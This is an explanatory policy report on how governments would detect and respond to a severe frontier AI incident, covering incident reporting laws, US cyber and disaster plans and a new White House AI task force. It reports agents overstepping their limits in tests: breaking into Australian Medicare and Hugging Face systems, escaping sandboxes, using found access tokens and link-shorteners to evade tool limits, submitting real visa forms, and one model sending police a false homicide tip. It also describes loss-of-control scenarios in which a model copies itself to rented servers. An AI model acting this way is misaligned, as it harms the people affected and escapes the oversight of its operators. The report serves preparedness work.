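# Government Crisis Response to a Severe Frontier AI Incident

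## What is a severe frontier AI incident, and how do governments normally run a crisis?

A severe frontier AI incident is an event involving one of the world's most capable AI models that causes or threatens harm on a national scale and calls for a government response within hours or days. Examples could include someone copying such a model out of a company's data centre, or an attacker using one to help black out a region or grow a pathogen. Governments have little practice with such events but a great deal with fires, floods, epidemics and computer intrusions, so in an AI emergency they would start from the plans and committees they already have for those.

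### Models, weights and agents

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 (2025), the state's law on large AI developers, uses a criterion that is easier to check, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But a developer with a more efficient method could build a dangerous model below that threshold. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definition every year, starting by January 2027. For crisis planning, it makes more sense to define frontier models by capability, as the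 most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training sets by adjusting the strength of the connections inside a large network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. The same is true of a model whose weights are stolen, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

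An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using websites or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as a rapidly growing source of risk. This is mostly because an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone checks its work, while a person who reads a chatbot's bad advice can still ignore it.

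### What counts as severe

Most AI problems are much less serious than a national emergency. Models produce made-up facts, faulty code and misleading advice, and companies, courts and regulators deal with the results at their usual pace.

SB 53's definition of a "catastrophic" risk gives a sense of where the upper end begins. It covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. A frontier model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include stolen weights and loss of control, but only where they have caused death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer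 to get round monitoring can qualify without an injury. Responders need to act on a theft of weights before anybody gets hurt, so a workable definition of a severe incident has to include threatened harm.

Slow damage also needs to be treated separately. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for a future in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away. This could turn out to be the larger danger, but no single event would prompt a minister to convene a committee about it. The UK's national risk register classes AI as a whole as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the register's method, which requires a likelihood estimate and a short time horizon, excludes the sudden, hard-to-predict AI events that a government would need to plan for.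 The objection seems right, because a risk that builds for years can still cause a sudden crisis.

### Four cases

Planners have converged on a fairly small set of emergencies. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, tested the US government against three: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues used loss of control, biological attack, cyberattack and the concentration of power. Concentration of power fits crisis response poorly. In one of their scenarios for it, none of the capabilities they had rated was indispensable, and they suggest that it may not be a problem for acute response at all. Without it, the two lists cover four cases: loss of control, theft of model weights, biological attack and cyberattack.

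If a model's weights were stolen, the first sign would probably be a security alert at the developer, such as a large unexplained transfer out of its network, or an intelligence report that someone abroad is running the model. The developer would still have its copy, and its customers would notice no difference.

When agents act outside human control, responders would first see computing activity that nobody can account for. Mengesha and colleagues' paper gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud machines, which might be discovered through a strange bill or a set of accounts with no owner. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves the established term "loss of control" for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent gets around its limits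 and engineers switch it off the same afternoon, the incident does not meet that definition. In the first hour, though, nobody may be able to tell whether an incident will meet it.

An AI-enabled cyberattack looks at first like any other. Services fail, or staff find their files encrypted. The speed of the attack and the number of victims may be the only signs that AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

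An AI-enabled biological attack would first appear in hospitals, as patients with illnesses unusual for the place or season. The evidence that AI was involved would be in someone's conversation history with a model, not in anything about the patients. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much the practical difficulty of getting and handling the materials still holds people back.

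In the cyber and biological cases, responders see the harm but may not know that AI contributed to it. After a theft of model weights, they know about the AI before there is any harm they can identify.

### The response cycle

Responders in most fields follow some version of the same sequence. Writers on AI emergencies tend to borrow the version used in computer security, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in 2012 as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

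Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files. Preparation covers what the hospital did beforehand, such as keeping backups and deciding who may order a shutdown. Detection and analysis begin when a nurse cannot open a record and a technician works out why. Containment means stopping the spread before the cause has been removed, here by unplugging the infected machines. Eradication means removing the malicious software and closing the security hole that let it in. During recovery, the hospital restores its files and reopens its services. Staff then review the incident and use what they learned to prepare for the next one. The order matters because machines reconnected before eradication is finished can be infected again.

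NIST has since replaced this model. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Of the new model's six functions, govern, identify and protect cover ongoing risk management, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Organizations apply lessons continuously instead of waiting for a final review. The old phases still map onto the new functions, and proposals for responding to a loss of control, including Gruetzemacher's, still follow the old cycle.

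### Who gives the orders

In the United States, the basic tool for settling who directs responders is the Incident Command System. *The Incident Command System*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), presents it as a structure for on-scene management that every agency in the country can share. One incident commander oversees four functions: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Everyone uses the same vocabulary, so a fire crew from one county can join another county's operation. According to FEMA's *Course Introduction*, the wider national system grew out of a scheme that Californian firefighters began in the 1970s. FEMA published the first national document in 2004 and intends the system for everything from traffic accidents to major disasters.

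Several organisations can have authority over the same incident. A chemical spill in a river on a state border, for example, involves two states, an environmental regulator and perhaps the coast guard. In these cases the organisations can use unified command, in which they set joint objectives and work from one plan. FEMA's *Unified Command* says that the arrangement has no single commander, and that agencies typically set it up when none of them has the authority or the resources to manage the incident alone. According to FEMA, each partner keeps authority over its own people and equipment. Unified command combines the powers its members already have but creates no new ones, so if no member can order a cloud company to switch off a customer, the group cannot do so either.

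A lead agency is the government body designated to direct the response to a given kind of emergency, including the work of people on the ground. In the UK this is called the lead government department, and for a pandemic it is the health department. In rare cases an emergency has no obvious lead department, and an AI incident could easily be one of them. The government's guidance, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, covers these cases. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, advises the prime minister on which department should lead and coordinates the response until one is chosen.

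When a crisis is too big for one department, it goes to a central committee, which in the United States is the National Security Council. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that people use the name for three things: the decision-making body that Congress created in 1947, the staff who support it, and the process the White House uses to settle questions between agencies. Much of the work happens in two lower committees. The Principals Committee generally brings together the heads of the departments concerned, and the Deputies Committee brings together their seconds-in-command. President Trump wrote in the memorandum that organised the current council, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, 2025), that threats "often do not fit neatly" into the categories that single departments exist to handle.

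The British equivalent is COBR, short for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The UK government's main crisis doctrine is *The Amber Book* (2025), which replaced an older manual in April 2025. The Cabinet Office summary of it describes a tiered response, with local responders at the bottom, then the lead department, then COBR. The new edition also gives the Cabinet Office a larger role, with the office itself taking on a leadership role in crises that have "whole-of-system implications", as Civil Service World reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

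Governments use severity levels to decide how far up to escalate an incident. The UK's Government Communication Service uses three, and COBR does not usually meet for the lowest, which covers local floods and rail accidents. The US has a separate scale for cyber incidents. Such scales work best when the damage is visible, though the UK government's 2010 overview of its arrangements, now superseded, counted an emergency as serious if it "has, or threatens," a wide impact. In principle, that covers a stolen model that nobody has yet misused. Somebody still has to judge how large the threat is, but planners can rely somewhat less on that judgement if they agree in advance on a trigger, an observable condition that activates a stated response.

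Three more terms come up often. An after-action report is an official review of what responders did in a crisis or exercise, what failed and what should change. A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through a fictional crisis. Surge capacity means the extra skilled people a government can bring in quickly during an emergency.

### What the machinery takes for granted

These arrangements rest on assumptions that go unstated because they hold well enough for emergencies like wildfires. One is that the emergency happens in a particular place. Incident command is designed to work "on-scene", and the British tiers start with local responders because there is normally a locality. Another is that responders can find the cause, since they can't begin eradication until they know what to remove.

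A third concerns who controls the equipment. Nelson and colleagues advise every organisation to write down who may confiscate, disconnect or shut down its equipment, and to settle by contract what an outside provider may do on its behalf. This works for an organisation responding within its own systems, or for a government dealing with a power company it already regulates. It helps much less when the model, the data centre and the logs all belong to private firms, some of them abroad, with which the government has no such agreement.

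The last assumption is that experts agree on what is happening. Fire scientists may disagree about where a fire will spread, but they can agree that there is one. Experts have no such shared basis for judging a loss of control over AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

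Agents outside human control strain all four assumptions at once. Copies may be running in several countries on other people's machines, and the developer may be unable to explain why the model did what it did. Stolen weights mainly strain the assumptions about place and control. Investigators can inspect the server the file was taken from, but the copy that matters is wherever the thief has put it. A cyberattack also spreads across borders and through private networks, though cyber responders have long experience of both. They are less used to a case where an AI company that is neither the victim nor the attacker may hold part of the evidence, and perhaps the quickest way to stop the attack. A biological attack fits existing crisis arrangements best, because patients are in particular hospitals and doctors can treat them without knowing that AI was involved. To prevent a second attack, however,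 investigators may need to know which model helped and who was using it.

A little evidence supports this ordering. Mengesha and colleagues rated whether a generically competent government could improvise various response capabilities in time, across a library of 28 scenarios. They judged that existing institutions could partly absorb the biological and cyber scenarios, but not loss of control. In the worst loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities studied had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would make the response fail. This was a small pilot in which the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and had at most two ratings for each. They describe the results as tentative. The study did not treat stolen weights as a separate class.

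## How would a government learn that an incident was under way?

A government's crisis response can't start until someone in government learns of the emergency. Anyone can see a flood, and doctors notice when many patients have the same strange illness. When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the people affected may see only a badly completed web form, and only people at the company running the agent can tell where it came from. The American and Australian governments both learned of incidents like this in the autumn of 2026. In each case, the company had known for more than a week, and the first event had happened months earlier.

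### Who notices first

The developer usually knows first because it keeps transcripts of what its models were told to do, how they reasoned and which actions they took, while outsiders see only the actions. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends "more reliable agent attribution", meaning better ways to trace an action to the agent behind it.

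Developers also monitor how customers use their models. WDBO reported that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups, among others. One user asked for help making a virus more harmful. For a biological plot, such a warning could come well before the first patient.

A company can hold evidence of an incident for months without reading it. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. After that disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents of its own, according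 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as severe. OpenAI discovered its Australian incident in much the same way, during a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. One company's disclosure led to discoveries at two companies, which is a reason to share incident reports with other developers as well as with a government.

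Victims and cyber defenders are the next most likely source, though a victim will probably report the incident as an ordinary hack. A national cyber agency can compare reports from several victims, but it would still need the developer's records to confirm that an AI agent was responsible.

A government can learn of an incident directly if it is running the test itself. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates frontier models, reported on a hacking exercise it had set for Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had the transcripts, so it did not have to wait for a company to report the incident. A government has this direct access only to the runs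 it conducts, which are a tiny share of the total.

According to GovAI, the public found out about the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI does not list whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, but this proves little about the agencies, which may well have known things they did not publish. Both sources matter most when the developer is unaware of an incident or does not want to disclose it. An intelligence agency might spot a foreign group running a stolen model, and an employee can report an incident that managers have decided not to report. California's SB 53 protects some employees who do so.

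There may be no developer monitoring an open-weight model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. No frontier company would have had a transcript of this activity, or would have one if a stolen model were running on the thief's own computers.

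### The visa applications and the homicide tip

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had been applying for visas. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all through the public form on the department's website. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised the department's systems.

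Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, not to get anyone into the country. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the live site and submitted it incomplete.

In the second case, Anthropic had told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in,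 entering personal data or making purchases, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed cases of unintended model actions involving government agencies, which it did not name. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. Some cases were less innocent than the form submission. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in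 the settings of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it.

OpenAI's case, which became public in September, was a clearer intrusion. On 18 June one of its agents got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It sent commands through the public reporting page, and the server carried them out even though the agent had not logged in. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

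None of these incidents comes close to a severe frontier AI incident, but they are the best available evidence on how long news of an incident takes to reach a government.

### Where the time went

| Incident (2026) | Event | Developer found it | Government told | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australian systems | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 81 or 82 days |
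| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

Philadelphia's police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The company found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine or ten days later. For the Medicare portal, the corresponding periods were roughly 58 and 26 days.

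Deadlines in reporting laws tend to run from discovery, so they don't limit how long a company takes to discover an incident. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both given notice within 24 hours of discovery, the Australian government would still have waited about 59 days, and Philadelphia 73. A short deadline is still worth having, since it would have shortened Australia's wait by most of a month. To shorten the waits further, companies would have to read their transcripts sooner.

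The Australian case also shows that a notice can go unanswered for days after it is sent. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on reports in the Guardian, says that staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, on 15 September. It first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the notice. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before writing, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A contact point that developers know about and that is staffed around the clock would be a cheap remedy for both failures.

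### A federal demand without a federal law

Within a day of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The task force's leaders said in the statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, that "this notification and remediation process is not optional."

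The statement set no penalties and cited no statute. It referred to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. The memorandum appears to be the accord that AI executives had signed at the White House in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI firms. Nearly two months later, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. A company that ignored the demand would risk the administration's anger, which may be enough to deter a firm with federal contracts. The consequences are less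 clear for a company that reported late and said it was still investigating.

The demand also did not name anyone to report to. On 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to Stan, the task force also started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending in mid-February 2027, and did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. In mid-November, Michael was still working with the companies on common protocols.

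By then the task force had also advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials had reportedly concluded that existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. These details may be unreliable because Emergent, a software vendor, relies on one unnamed official and gives inconsistent dates for the meeting.

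The advice addresses a real problem. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this is just what a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want. But advice to federal agencies would not stop a private lawsuit or a state attorney general, and an agency could presumably decline to follow it. GovAI also favours some protection for companies that report early, but proposes to pilot it alongside mandatory reporting. The federal government has so far offered the protection without legally requiring companies to report.

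### What the laws require

Binding duties to report incidents come from US states and the European Union. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way.

| | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the recipient must then do |
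|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly limited to cases of death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable public authority | Review reports and publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish an annual report |
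| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents": death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No independent investigation required; the office may open its own |
| US federal demand | "Incidents involving their models", not defined | "Immediately" | Channel still being designed | Nothing specified |

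Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. GovAI reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell short of the state's threshold. The visa applications and the homicide tip injured nobody, so they seem unlikely to qualify.

Europe's definition is also mainly about harm that has already happened, and arguably did not cover the Hugging Face case either. The European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Under the EU's more specific voluntary code of practice, these developers should submit a first report within five days of a serious breach, including theft of model weights. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, though it may not have been required to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

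For a crisis planner, the weakest part of these laws is in the last column of the table. They treat a report mainly as material for oversight. California's emergency office, for example, may pass a report to the federal government but doesn't have to. The laws don't require recipients to warn affected organisations or call in the people who would run a response. A developer could report on time, and the officials who would convene the National Security Council or COBR might still not hear about the incident.

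The state laws may change, since New York is still working out its regulation and Congress could override them all. Congress had apparently not done so by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that US reporting requirements rested largely on state rules.

Australia may go further than any of them. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This wording would cover an agent that misbehaves without injuring anyone. However, the government has committed only to considering such reporting, and it did not publish the review's findings.

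### Reporting a broken assumption instead of a harm

One proposal would drop harm from the definition of an incident and instead count any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case". The developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. The name recalls the safety case used for nuclear plants and railways, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. A national security case would presumably make the same sort of argument about threats such as stolen weights or agents outside human control.

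If Anthropic's case had included the claim that its test agents could not act on live government systems, the first visa application would have disproved it in May. The company would have had to notify the government within a day of finding out, whether or not an unprocessed visa form counts as harm. The State Department would have heard at the end of September, perhaps a week earlier than it did.

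The notice would also have been more informative, which is the more useful gain. A developer's case would probably claim that the company can detect an agent acting outside its task. That claim failed too, because nobody noticed for more than three months. An official with the case on file would have learned that the company's monitoring had missed an agent working on a federal website since May, which is more worrying than 20 incomplete forms.

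The homicide tip is harder to classify. The model broke no explicit instruction, because nobody had told it not to submit forms. The incident would have contradicted a claim that the developer's agents do not deceive members of the public, but not a claim that they follow their instructions. Whether an incident counts against a developer's claims therefore depends heavily on how they are worded, and a developer that wanted to avoid trouble would word them vaguely. A government official would have to read each case when the company files it and send back any that make no specific claims.

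The other difficulty is the number of reports. A model that uses link-shortening services to get round the limits of a web tool has technically weakened a claim about containment, but a national security official does not need to hear about it within 24 hours, so the rule would need to grade incidents by seriousness. Voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October has a simpler test. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The word "significant" excludes trivial cases but leaves each company to decide what it means. The guidance also defines near misses, which GovAI would include in mandatory reporting. Either definition would cover the visa case, which state law as written would not.

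### Bad tests or badly behaved models?

Some critics think the alarm over these incidents is misplaced. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic occurred because the companies built faulty test environments, not because models outsmarted the people overseeing them. Thallam also argues that following years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures.

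Much of the evidence fits this. In the four Anthropic incidents involving outside systems that came to light in July and August, a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it wasn't. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The visa applications began when a practice form failed to load. Anthropic says it relied on a single layer of defence in its tests where it needed several.

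The company does not accept this as the full explanation, though. It blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the systems they encountered were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do damage in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer has some reason to make its models sound formidable, as Thallam hints, but little obvious reason to call them reckless.

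Two other cases are harder to blame on faulty test environments. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went outside its assignment in about a fifth of the runs. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. More layers of protection might have contained them, but the environment had not been left open. Faulty environments seem to explain how most of the agents got out, but they explain less well why the agents kept going.

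The two sides hold similar views on reporting. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime, and a department that receives a bogus visa application needs to know about it whatever the cause. The cause matters more for what responders do next. Engineers can close a misconfigured test environment in an afternoon, but a model's tendency to work around restrictions persists wherever the model is used, including by customers. A first notice should therefore describe the test set-up, the instructions and the model's actions in enough detail for an outsider to assess the cause. In 2026 the notices mostly came from companies investigating themselves. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure in October but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

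## Who would be in charge?

The United States has no public federal plan that designates an agency to direct the response to an AI emergency. Officials would have to treat the incident as a cyberattack, an outbreak or a general disaster, and that choice would decide who led. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with governments on AI emergencies, notes that governments do have playbooks for cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also notes that a law requiring companies to report incidents does not provide for a response to them.

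### The cyber plan

Officials would most likely turn first to the plan for cyber incidents. Its basic rules come from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, usually called PPD-41, which President Obama approved in July 2016. Companies had complained that they did not know whom to call after an attack. Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer the question "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

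Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* describes a policy under which three agencies each lead one part of the response. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means finding out who is behind an attack and stopping them. The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems and repair the damage. The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

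Suppose criminals encrypt the files of a chain of hospitals. FBI agents collect the logs and try to trace the attackers. Homeland Security's engineers help the hospitals isolate infected machines and check whether other hospitals have the same security hole. Intelligence staff gather what the spy agencies know about the group. All three efforts start at once. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts the directive into practice, adds a fourth line of work for the victim's own response, according to SiliconANGLE's *CISA releases draft updates to National Cyber Incident Response for public comment* (2024).

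No single agency commands the whole response. For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which works much like a unified command. Above it is the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that handles policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" as the committee's chair.

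Officials use a six-level severity scale to decide whether an incident is significant. Matthews summarises the scale in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed, or too minor to matter |
| 1 | Green | Wider consequences unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider consequences possible |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable harm expected, for example to national security, public safety or the economy |
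| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant harm expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives |

An incident counts as significant from level 3 upwards. Because the scale measures expected harm, a theft of model weights could in principle rate level 3 or higher before anyone had misused the model. This is better than California's reporting law, which mostly requires a report only after an injury. But someone would have to estimate what the thief could do with the model and how soon, and the cyber agencies have little experience of doing this. Agents outside human control would be even harder to rate, and two competent officials could give the same unusual cloud bill ratings as far apart as white and red.

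### An unfinished update and a smaller agency

The cyber plan predates the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would carry out much of it. Congress created CISA, the part of Homeland Security that now handles asset response, in 2018. The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator that same year, and Congress created a National Cyber Director in 2021. Somebody would presumably chair the Cyber Response Group in an emergency, but an outsider cannot tell who from the original plan.

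An update was supposed to deal with changes like these. CISA released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) in December 2024, marked as "pre-decisional" and not the government's final position. The agency later extended the comment deadline from mid-January to 14 February 2025. The update appears to have stalled after that. Matthews still used the draft as the source for the severity scale and the agencies' roles when he explained the government's plans to Newsweek readers in late 2026.

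CISA also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Its formal role is unchanged, but it has fewer engineers to send to a victim. This probably matters more than the unfinished plan. The draft keeps the 2016 division of labour, in which the FBI pursues the attacker and CISA helps the victim, so finishing the plan would not have settled who leads when the problem is an AI system with no attacker behind it.

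### Disasters and outbreaks

The National Response Framework is the federal plan for emergencies of every kind, and it deals mostly with their consequences. It divides federal help into support functions such as transport, energy and public health, and names a department to coordinate each. The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the overall response, usually through FEMA, and governors ask for federal help when their own resources run out. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out several states, federal agencies would use the framework to provide generators, fuel and shelter, as they would in any other blackout, but it would not help anyone find the attacker or switch off a model.

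Biological incidents have their own annex to the federal operational plans. Broadly, the Department of Health and Human Services leads the public health and medical response, and the FBI leads the criminal investigation if someone may have released the pathogen deliberately. FEMA can coordinate wider support. The two lead agencies' priorities conflict at hospitals, where doctors want to treat patients and clean up quickly while investigators want to collect samples and interview witnesses. Health officials and the FBI have known about this conflict for years and have procedures for joint investigations, but they have no comparable history of working with an AI developer.

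### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research under secretary; Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who has run the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

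These are senior people with access to the president, which counts for a lot in a crisis, but their authority is less clear. When Trump announced the Force, he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted, and Stan reports that it has no basis in statute. It can therefore give orders only through powers its members or the president already hold. For example, Clayton can task intelligence agencies, but heading the Force does not let Clayton order a data centre to shut down.

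At the October meeting that started its 120-day period, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Those topics could cover all four kinds of severe incident, although stolen weights are not listed.

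Most of the assigned tasks concern relations with the companies. Michael is building the channel for incident reports. Stan reported after the first meeting that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. In December, officials from the Force met six companies and set a deadline for them to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

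None of these tasks is operational. According to published accounts of its charter, the Force studies problems, negotiates with companies and collects warnings, but has no role in directing a response. Even so, it would be hard to keep the Force out of a response. It reacted to the visa incident within a day by making a public demand of the whole industry, and Michael's reporting channel may soon make it the first part of government to hear of an incident. A sensible plan would specify what the Force does after receiving a report, especially whom it calls.

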